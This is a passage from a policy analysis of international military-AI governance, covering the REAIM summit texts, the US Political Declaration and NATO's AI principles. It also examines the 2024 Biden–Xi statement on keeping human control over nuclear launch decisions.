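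RSIS is a little strict about the network, because the Pathways encourage regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points. Its reading on nuclear weapons is clearly correct. Governments took "note" of the commission's report, which in diplomatic usage means neither approval nor disapproval, and singled out its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight.

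The commission's proposal is firmer than the Seoul sentence but, as RSIS describes it, narrower, because it covers only authorisation. A state could comply with such an agreement and still let software interpret warnings, rank options and tell a president how much time is left to decide. The Seoul wording covers more of that process but is not binding. An agreement that combined the two would require nuclear powers to accept binding rules on the internal workings of their command systems, which they are least willing to let others inspect.

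RSIS attributes the omission to this reluctance, noting that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The Pathways cite two other Assembly resolutions on military AI by number but omit that one. Reluctance to be bound explains why governments did not take up the commission's proposal, but it explains the loss of the Seoul sentence less well, because the United States and Britain had accepted that sentence in 2024 and it matched their declared policy.

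The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear command arguably still stands as a matter of procedure. The A Coruña text builds on the Blueprint and invites states to put its principles into practice, so a government that endorsed both documents has not withdrawn anything. But a principle becomes harder to abandon when drafters repeat it at every summit, and they left this one out at the first chance to repeat it. The 2024 Blueprint is therefore still the latest REAIM document a diplomat can quote on nuclear command.

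### Who endorsed, and why fewer did in 2026

Counts of supporting countries differ for the same summit because governments can add their names later and because officials round. At the close of the summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the Dutch foreign minister claimed more than 60 countries (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. RSIS puts the figure at more than 50. On 12 September 2024, the South Korean government announced 61 for the Seoul summit, to which Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give 63 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace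 research institute SIPRI.

Endorsement fell sharply in 2026. When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 attending states had endorsed the Pathways, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report. That was 41%, compared with roughly 64% of the 96 countries represented in Seoul. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list. The Pathways was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

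Delegates gave Waldersee several explanations, including that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant about joint agreements. The Spanish list offers some support for this. Eight NATO members are missing from it, including the United States as well as Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection. But Finland, Norway and Romania, which also border Russia or Ukraine, did endorse. Washington had already refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, so its absence in A Coruña was not surprising.

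The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two rivals may both be safer if both accept limits, but neither does because each fears being the only one. This describes an arms race well but is a less convincing reason for refusing to endorse the Pathways, which are not binding and let states withhold whatever they consider sensitive, so a government could have endorsed them and changed very little. Perhaps some governments feared that the text would be the first step towards firmer rules, or that critics at home would quote it against them.

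Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Pathways are more specific about national practice than the earlier texts, and suggest audit trails, certification, and a senior official responsible for military AI. Afina's colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in 2024 that many countries might drop out if the process moved too fast. But detail alone probably did not cause the drop in endorsements, because 61 states endorsed the Seoul text, which Brekelmans also called a move "towards action".

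RSIS adds that the summit, planned for the second half of 2025, took place several months late and that governments lost momentum in the meantime. It rejects the idea that a parallel process at the UN General Assembly drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI. That shows they meant the two processes to support each other. Still, a foreign ministry with one arms control officer may have decided that the UN process was enough.

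### Will there be a fourth summit?

The Pathways call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, so the drafters expected another summit. But according to RSIS, the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether one would follow in 2027. If there is a next host, the choice would show whether middle powers are willing to continue without Washington and Beijing. RSIS raised similar doubts in January 2025, when the third summit had no date or host, but that summit did take place.

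RSIS wants any future meeting to move beyond outcome documents. In 2025 it proposed working groups, each led by one of the co-hosts and supported by an expanded Global Commission with money from the endorsing states. The obvious task for a group on escalation would be to turn the 2026 suggestion about crisis communication into an arrangement that two governments could sign. Greece and Türkiye could try it first, but a working group could do little for the Taiwan Strait unless China and the United States came back.

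## What do the Political Declaration and NATO's AI strategy ask of their members?

States that endorse the Political Declaration agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous systems, and keep a way to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways. NATO members have made nearly the same commitments in the alliance's AI strategy. Neither text deals with escalation between states, and neither mentions nuclear weapons, although the Declaration's first version did. A few of the measures could still prevent or shorten an accidental clash, mostly through work that armed forces do long before one starts.

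### A common American source

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO adopted six of its own in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, calls the two sets "substantially similar" and describes the Declaration as a way to internationalise both.

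Michael Horowitz wrote the Declaration while he was a Pentagon official, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from his university. He also co-wrote the automation-bias experiment and the proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement. But Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit staff across the Defense and State Departments as well as allies and partners. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the text, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army's most senior lawyer. They wrote their commentary partly to promote the Declaration, so it is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to how well the measures will work.

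### From twelve statements to ten measures

The State Department published the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, at the REAIM summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve of its statements. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, a 2024 analysis by Depp, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that no other government publicly signed it. The United States then negotiated a new version with other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023.

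The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, lettered A to J, in the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing them | Nothing |
| Care in using AI | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
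| Shutting systems down | Design systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them | "appropriate safeguards", with disengaging or deactivating as an example |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, and also transparent to the relevant defence personnel |
| Automation bias | Nothing | Training should reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | Legal reviews | Legal reviews, and considering how AI could improve protection |
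| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Nothing |

Two changes besides the loss of the nuclear sentence also weakened the Declaration, although Depp regards only that loss as serious and the other changes as improvements or very minor. One removed "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Without it, only the measure on training explicitly requires human judgement. The other changed the shutdown measure. In February, a state was supposed to build in an off switch, but since November it has been able to choose a different safeguard and argue that it is appropriate.

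The drafters kept the commitment to continue discussing the practices, although Depp writes that the revision abandoned it. They moved it to a closing list of what endorsing states "will" do. They did drop the reference to exports, which might have led a government to ask what its customers do with the armed drones it sells them.

### Why the nuclear sentence went

The February sentence matched almost word for word the one that the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022 and that reappeared in Seoul in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted it at the time and called it a "cardinal proposal". The November text has no such sentence. The Japanese copy, the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce and AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a copy in a database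 of AI policy documents, all omit it.

The reason is less certain. Depp attributes the omission to signatories who felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them, but he names no source. Steene and Jenks go through the text measure by measure and don't mention the missing sentence.

The list of endorsers makes his account plausible. Ireland, Malta and San Marino appear in the launch statement, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and all three are parties to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Austria, which later helped run the Declaration's working groups, is also a party to the treaty. A government that wants nobody to have nuclear weapons can see a rule on how to decide to use them as permission. The drafters in Seoul addressed that concern ten months later with their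 clause about a world free of nuclear weapons.

The omission may also have helped bring in Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Israel endorsed the Declaration in 2024 but did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which contains the sentence. Israel may have had other reasons for both choices, and no official has connected them.

Depp thought losing the provision would barely affect American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already committed the United States to human control. He wanted Washington to pursue the provision with the other permanent members of the Security Council instead. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI*, also called for a separate commitment by the nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win", since the three Western powers already followed the principle in practice.

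The November text still applies to nuclear forces because it covers all military AI. Steene and Jenks explain that this includes software that advises leaders or combines intelligence data. A program that interprets missile warnings would therefore need testing, trained users and a defined purpose. It would also need senior oversight, since it surely counts as "high-consequence". But the Declaration no longer specifically requires people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could test an automated launch system thoroughly, have a minister approve it, and claim to have followed all ten measures. Critics could point only to the preamble, which refers to using AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

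SIPRI (2025) describes the governance of AI in nuclear command as centred on keeping a "human in the loop". Without its nuclear sentence, the Declaration has no rule about the human in the nuclear loop, but it has several about the software that person relies on to know what is happening.

### What could interrupt an escalation

In the strait example, a boat's software mistakes a flare for a shot and the boat returns fire within a second. Most of the ten measures could help only before the boat leaves port.

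Legal review under measure B would probably not catch the problem. A reviewer asks whether the navy can use the boat lawfully, and a boat that fires only at vessels its software identifies as having fired at it may well pass. A reviewer would have even less reason to object to a strike on a rival's early-warning radar, which can be lawful.

Senior oversight, under measure C, is more promising. An engineer may see a one-second response as a performance target, while a senior official with some political experience is more likely to ask what happens if the boat is wrong. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use. They cite the Pentagon's directive, which requires senior reviews of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and before the weapons enter service. The official could insist on a longer delay or a cap on shots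 only before the boat is used.

Testing, under measure I, reduces the chance that the boat makes the mistake at all. Steene and Jenks say that testing should be more rigorous where failure would have worse consequences, but neither they nor the Declaration give an error rate. The arithmetic shows how demanding a serious standard would be. If a system errs in a share q of encounters, the chance that it passes n independent trials without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a navy to be 95% confident that the true rate is below q, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

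n ≈ 3 / q

To show that the boat errs less than once in 1,000 encounters, the navy needs about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. To show less than once in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The trials must also resemble conditions in the strait, including flares, and a major software update may mean starting again. A ministry could run 200 trials without an error at a well-lit test range and call this "appropriate and rigorous", although it would have shown only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

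Measure G, on training, most directly addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Steene and Jenks argue that operators who understand a system's capabilities and limits are less prone to this bias. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that deep knowledge reduces it but a little knowledge does not, so the word "sufficiently" in the measure is important.

Under measure H, systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Steene and Jenks explain that a system without a defined purpose is more likely to produce unintended results. One such result was the false report about a Chinese ship that an American analyst produced with a chatbot in spring 2026, more than two years after the United States endorsed the measure. It is unclear whether the military had ever defined the chatbot's purpose, but the case shows how little an endorsement guarantees about the way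 an individual analyst uses AI.

Only measure J, on detecting and responding to unintended behaviour, is designed for when things go wrong. Suppose a supervisor needs a minute to notice that a boat is firing, decide that it shouldn't be, and send the order to stop. If the boat fires every five seconds, it will have fired twelve times by then. The order may save other ships and support a minister's claim that the attack was a mistake, but it comes too late to prevent the incident. If the radio link is jammed, the order won't arrive. A commander may also hesitate to disarm a boat that the other side is by now shooting at.

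An automatic safeguard could act sooner. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor their own flight and destroy themselves faster than a person could order it. Software can easily tell when a rocket has left its planned path. The boat in the strait is harder to check because it is returning fire as designed, and its only error is registering a shot that no one fired. Detecting that error requires a second source of information, such as an acoustic sensor that would have picked up no shot. A simpler solution is to make the boat stop after one round and wait for a person.

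Measure J is broader than the CCW text in one respect. Steene and Jenks write that the unintended consequences it covers may result from lawful conduct, and that the systems concerned need not be weapons. A rival's fear after a legal strike on its radar could therefore count as an unintended consequence. A conscientious ministry might have its targeting software flag any site that may serve nuclear forces, but the measure doesn't clearly require this, because a program that ranks the radar highly as a target is working as intended.

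The auditing measure, F, would help after an incident, because good records would let a government establish quickly that its boat had malfunctioned, so that it could tell others. But the records only have to be open to the state's "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders have no right to see them. The Declaration does not provide for showing them to the government whose ship was hit.

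### Who endorsed, and what the working groups did

Harris announced 31 endorsing states. Steene and Jenks count 32, probably including the United States. The Pentagon's news service reported 47 later that month (Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), and the total had reached 54 by the following March. The last dated count is from 27 November 2024, when the State Department's website listed some 58 countries, according to Penn Global.

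Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the Political Declaration: the United States, Britain, France and Israel. China, Russia and North Korea have not, and India and Pakistan had not when Depp wrote in March 2024. China did endorse the REAIM Call to Action, a general text on military AI, at the same summit in The Hague where the State Department presented the first version of the Declaration. The Dutch and South Koreans had organised the Call to Action, so China may have objected to American sponsorship of the Declaration, though the American text was also more specific.

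Endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, at least six of which had not endorsed the Political Declaration. According to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

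There is little public evidence of what the groups achieved. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the notice for a side event at the UN, mentions expert exchanges, sharing of best practices and capacity-building, meaning help for states with less experience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and suggests that the REAIM process might take it over. Such work is useful to a small ministry that has never written a test plan for AI, but no public account credits the groups with an agreed error rate or a procedure for reporting accidents. The process stopped when the US administration changed in January 2025, according to Just Security.

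### NATO's six principles

NATO's allies agreed on their first AI strategy in October 2021. In the published summary, they commit to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows six principles.

| NATO principle | What it requires | Closest measure in the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law | B, legal review |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | E, appropriate care |
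| Explainability and traceability | AI that is understandable, with methods and sources open to review | F, auditing |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | H and I, defined uses and testing |
| Governability | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to act on unintended behaviour | J, safeguards |
| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps against unintended bias | D, bias |

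None of the six principles in NATO's AI strategy matches the Political Declaration's measure on training people to resist automation bias, and none requires a human to approve a use of force.

In September 2026 American and Russian diplomats pressed for cuts to the CCW report, and the terms that disappeared included reliability, traceability and explainability. All three appear in the names of NATO principles that the United States had accepted five years earlier, and the Pentagon's own list also includes reliability and traceability. This weakens the objection that nobody knows what such words mean, but doesn't refute it. A vague word still does less harm in a strategy that an alliance interprets for itself than in a text that could become a treaty and that an adversary's lawyers would also read.

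Governability is the principle that matters most in a crisis. In NATO's 2021 summary, the allies promise to keep AI to its intended functions, to let people work with it properly, and to be able to spot side effects and step in when a system misbehaves. Switching the system off is only one example of stepping in, as in the November version of the Declaration. The limits of measure J in the strait therefore apply here too. The ally that owns the boat needs a working radio link, a supervisor who notices in time, and an independent way to tell that the behaviour is unintended.

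The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel of technology executives and academics, drafted the Pentagon's principles in 2019. Its version of governability called for human or automated shutdown of systems that showed unintended "escalatory or other behavior". The version the Pentagon adopted a few months later omitted the word "escalatory", which is also missing from NATO's version and the Declaration's. In principle, "unintended behaviour" still includes escalation. But without the word "escalatory", a test engineer can stop at checking whether the system did what its specification required, without considering how another state would react.

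Deciding what counts as unintended is especially hard for an alliance. If an Estonian boat fires by mistake in the Baltic, Turkey and Portugal may have to decide within hours whether to help defend Estonia or try to restrain it. Common standards for shutting systems down and keeping records would help them find out whether the firing was a mistake, which is one of the better arguments for having NATO principles as well as national ones.

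### Testing, and the bodies in charge

In October 2022 NATO established a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. NATO (2022) describes the board as the focal point for its efforts to govern responsible AI. The board is a forum for the allies, and each ally remains responsible for approving its own weapons. The 2021 strategy also provides for AI test centres linked to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO body that supports new technology, and commits NATO to appropriate risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies the same six principles to systems that use AI.

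The allies issued a revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. It keeps the six principles and concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. One of its goals is an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that uses the DIANA centres. Much remained to be done, since the allies aimed for "key elements" of such a system and the summary says that NATO still needed to understand which testers, laboratories and certification bodies were available.

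The revision also creates a problem for the reliability principle. NATO's 2024 summary describes frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems, as "multi-purpose", while the principle still requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. A staff officer can ask the same chatbot to summarise a report and to judge a rival's intentions, and testing it on the first task gives the ministry little evidence of how reliably it does the second. Allies could solve this by approving a model for particular tasks and blocking the rest, but the summary contains no such instruction.

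Both strategies also aim to speed up adoption. The 2024 summary calls it "vital" for NATO to use new technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. The allies agreed to measurable steps for integrating AI through the defence planning process, in which NATO sets targets for each member's forces. The published summary mentions no comparable targets for safety. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies added a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months as a general rule. Thorough testing can fit within such a deadline, but a project manager who is running late will find it easier to cut the testing than to miss the target.

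### Escalation and nuclear forces in NATO's texts

In the 2021 summary, NATO warns that AI will "escalate the speed of the threats we face". This refers to the pace of attacks on the alliance, and the published text does not address whether allied AI could start or widen a conflict. The 2024 summary lists disinformation, election interference and attacks on allied AI among the dangers. It calls the safety concerns about new AI "significant, particularly for military use" but does not connect them to a crisis between states.

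These are summaries, so the full strategies may contain more. When the revised strategy came out, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the full document had not been released and that the summary gave few details.

Neither summary mentions nuclear forces, which makes sense given how NATO divides its work. Allies discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France. Under NATO's stated procedure, a nuclear mission by allied aircraft would need that group's political approval as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The nuclear powers themselves control the warning systems and launch orders, so an AI strategy written for 32 defence ministries would not be the natural place to regulate them.

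A drawback of this separation is that the published texts don't show who would check software that supports nuclear planning or consultation. On paper the six principles cover it, because they apply to "all types of AI applications". The review board's public task is to put the principles into practice, but the Nuclear Planning Group works largely in secret and has published nothing comparable about AI, though its members may have discussed the subject at length. An outside government trying to judge whether AI shapes NATO's nuclear decisions can rely only on the 2022 promise by Washington, London and Paris.

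### What a voluntary text among friends can do

The Declaration's clearest advantage is speed. In under nine months, the United States went from a draft with no other supporters to a revised text with 31, while the CCW group has worked since 2017 without producing a treaty. The Declaration also covers decision-support software, and states with very different armed forces were able to join, including Malawi, Libya, Singapore and Japan.

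Kahn makes the strongest case for the Political Declaration's value in a crisis. She calls it the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI and compares such measures with those of the Cold War. The Washington–Moscow hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and advance notice of troop movements each dealt with a different part of the same problem. In her view, governments reduce the risk of unintended war when they make their intentions clear and their systems reliable.

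The comparison has a weakness because both sides took part in all three Cold War measures, while the Declaration is closer to allies agreeing on how to maintain their own systems. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the endorsers "a hodgepodge of nations" and said that the countries whose military AI should cause the most worry "are not present" (The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*). Depp, who supports the Declaration, similarly wrote that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior".

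The measures can still help if a rival hasn't joined. In the earlier model of two navies, serious fighting became about half as frequent when only one side cut its errors tenfold, which it could do without the other's agreement. Even a government that expects nothing from China or Russia therefore has good reason to follow measures I and J.

The harder objection is that other states cannot tell whether an endorsing state has followed the Political Declaration's measures. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate, and there is no reporting format or inspection. A rival cannot distinguish a navy that has cut its errors tenfold from one whose government has merely endorsed the Declaration, so it will plan for the worse one. The improvement may prevent a mistaken shot, but if one happens anyway, the rival will be no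 more likely to believe it was a mistake.

A Stop Killer Robots official called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the American Journal of International Law note. The suspicion was reasonable, since the United States prefers voluntary rules to a treaty. But Austria, one of the most persistent advocates of a treaty in Geneva, endorsed the Declaration and agreed to chair a working group, which suggests that it did not think it had to choose between the two. The endorsing states also agreed that their commitments were "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

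Any state can adopt the ten measures without endorsing the Declaration. China already tests its weapons and has its own reasons to want to be able to shut them off, so its officials may object less to the content than to signing a list that began in the Pentagon. If so, Washington would have a better chance of agreeing with Beijing on one or two of the measures in a text the two governments wrote together.

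## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear launch decisions in November 2024?

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed in one sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. The sentence covers only the launch decision. It does not cover software that reports an attack, chooses targets or advises a leader, where most of the known dangers of AI in nuclear command would begin.

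### The two accounts, word by word

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" but has identical wording from "the need" onwards, which suggests that diplomats settled the wording beforehand. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson gave a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed".

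| Account | Verb | Nuclear wording | Caution about military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes, in the next sentence |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, main readout | "stressed" | Identical | None |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's account | "affirmed" | Identical | Yes, in the same sentence |

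The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" is small. The main readout's omission of the caution about military AI is more interesting, because Chinese state media circulated that version. The main readout also omits the presidents' agreement on the need to address AI's risks, which the spokesperson's account includes. The ministry hasn't explained the omissions, but it may have wanted to keep the main text short.

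In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear promise is a clause at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. It uses the word for "should" where the English has "the need to". The Chinese grammar also allows a second reading, in which the two countries should maintain a decision that humans control nuclear use. The ministry's English version allows only the first reading, in which humans control the decision.

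Several words in the statement leave governments a lot of room. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither side admitted that it needed to change anything. "Human" need not mean a president, and a submarine captain acting on delegated authority would satisfy it. "Use" doesn't cover putting missiles on alert or dispersing launchers, though a rival may find those steps almost as frightening. The sentence does cover every nuclear weapon, including short-range ones, and because it doesn't mention AI, it also applies to a crude automatic trigger that uses none.

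Some press reports changed the meaning slightly. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) referred to decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons, which usually means moving them into position. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), correctly described an agreement about decisions to use the weapons, but its headline suggested that the agreement covered control of the weapons themselves.

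### A statement without a document

The two governments signed nothing in Lima, but each published its own summary of the meeting. Neither summary defines "human control" or "decision". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the readout would present the statement as an agreement. But the phrase "affirmed the need", like the Seoul text, is weaker than a promise.

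The presidents also assigned no one to work out what the sentence meant. They had affirmed the need to bring government experts together on AI risk at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and a meeting followed six months later. In Lima they called for continued use of existing diplomatic and military channels but created no body for nuclear decisions. Sullivan said he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that the choice was up to China. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan acknowledged that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance it would carry the statement forward.

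### From Woodside to Geneva

American officials had wanted something similar since at least 2023. In a speech that year, Sullivan proposed a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before the Woodside summit, there were rumours that Biden would announce a ban on AI in several weapons, including nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2024). Sullivan confirmed in Lima that the two sides had not reached an agreement on nuclear decisions at Woodside.

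At a bilateral meeting in November 2023, US officials also proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and take steps to avoid clashes in space. By May 2024, China had given no substantive answer and had declined a further meeting, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made about human control. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond, according to *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (Torode, 2024).

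The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, American officials said they wanted to exchange views and did not want a joint statement. When asked whether the two countries might renounce AI in nuclear command, one official declined to "pre-judge any specifics", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024).

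Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet, and others from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Neither government listed its defence ministry or armed forces among the participants, so the people who run nuclear forces apparently did not attend.

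The two governments published few results from their first AI talks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Neither government's account mentions nuclear weapons. A week later, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a priority for the next round.

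The topic had come up in Geneva, if an American account is right. On 24 June Chhabra said publicly that China did not accept the American position, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had rejected it there. No Chinese official confirmed this. Chhabra said the American view was that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". That covers more than the sentence in Lima, because software that interprets missile warnings is near the decision but does not make it.

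### Why did Beijing change its mind?

China may have agreed partly because the wording was narrower than that of the Seoul Blueprint, which it did not endorse and which also covered actions that inform a launch decision. It's unclear how much Washington gave up, since Sullivan's 2023 proposal was also limited to authorising nuclear use.

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing's position had moved, Sullivan said he would leave others "to fill in the gaps". Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He explained that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the result as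 hard-won, but his account fits China's behaviour during 2024.

The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy may have helped bring about the agreement. It has brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since October 2019. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, and in August 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, said that the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and that the presidents then endorsed "this principle", according to the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The dialogue may have shown both governments that agreement was possible. But the American government had adopted the principle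 by 2022, so the dialogue's influence, if any, was probably greater in Beijing.

### What the promise cost China

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. A state that follows this policy can let people decide slowly, because its leaders can wait until a warhead has exploded on their territory, when they no longer need software to determine whether the attack is real. Such a state therefore loses little by giving up automated launch. In February 2024 China urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty with one another, Torode reported.

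The argument depends on China keeping to its no-first-use policy. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators in May 2024 that she had questions about how the policy fitted with the growth of China's arsenal. Liang and Kuramitsu cite a Pentagon estimate that the arsenal would grow from 500 warheads to 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also believes that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrive. China could still call such a launch retaliation, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide, which would make faster software more tempting.

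No-first-use also creates a reason to automate, because a government that has promised not to fire first must make sure that someone survives to give the order. The Soviet Union worried about this and built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". According to The Washington Times, it can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated, though other accounts say that a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision. China had about 500 warheads in early 2024 against 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to figures that RSIS cites, and it has more reason than Washington to fear a first strike on its command posts. In Lima, Xi accepted some limit on how far China could use automation to address that threat.

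### From sensor to launch order

The American launch procedure is the best known, so it is the clearest test of the sentence. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, US satellites detect heat that could come from missiles launched from western China. A missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States. After officers have checked the warning and briefed the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

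| Link in the chain | What AI might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars detect possible missiles | Separate rocket heat from fires or sunlight | No |
| Duty officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine sensor data and give a confidence score | No |
| Planners prepare targets and strike options | Choose targets and predict the enemy's reply | No |
| Military commanders and advisers brief the president | Summarise the attack, rank the options, recommend one | No, unless the advice leaves no real choice |
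| The president decides | Decide in the president's place | Yes |
| A command centre verifies and transmits the order | Route messages around jamming or damaged links | Only if software created or changed an order |
| Crews check the order and launch | Replace crew members | Probably not, if a person gave the order |

Suppose the satellite software mistakes sunlight on clouds for missiles, as the Soviet system did in 1983. Another program combines the data and puts the chance of an attack at 97%. A third drafts three options that all assume the attack is real. The president chooses the smallest and sends the order himself. The United States would have started a nuclear war by mistake while complying with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

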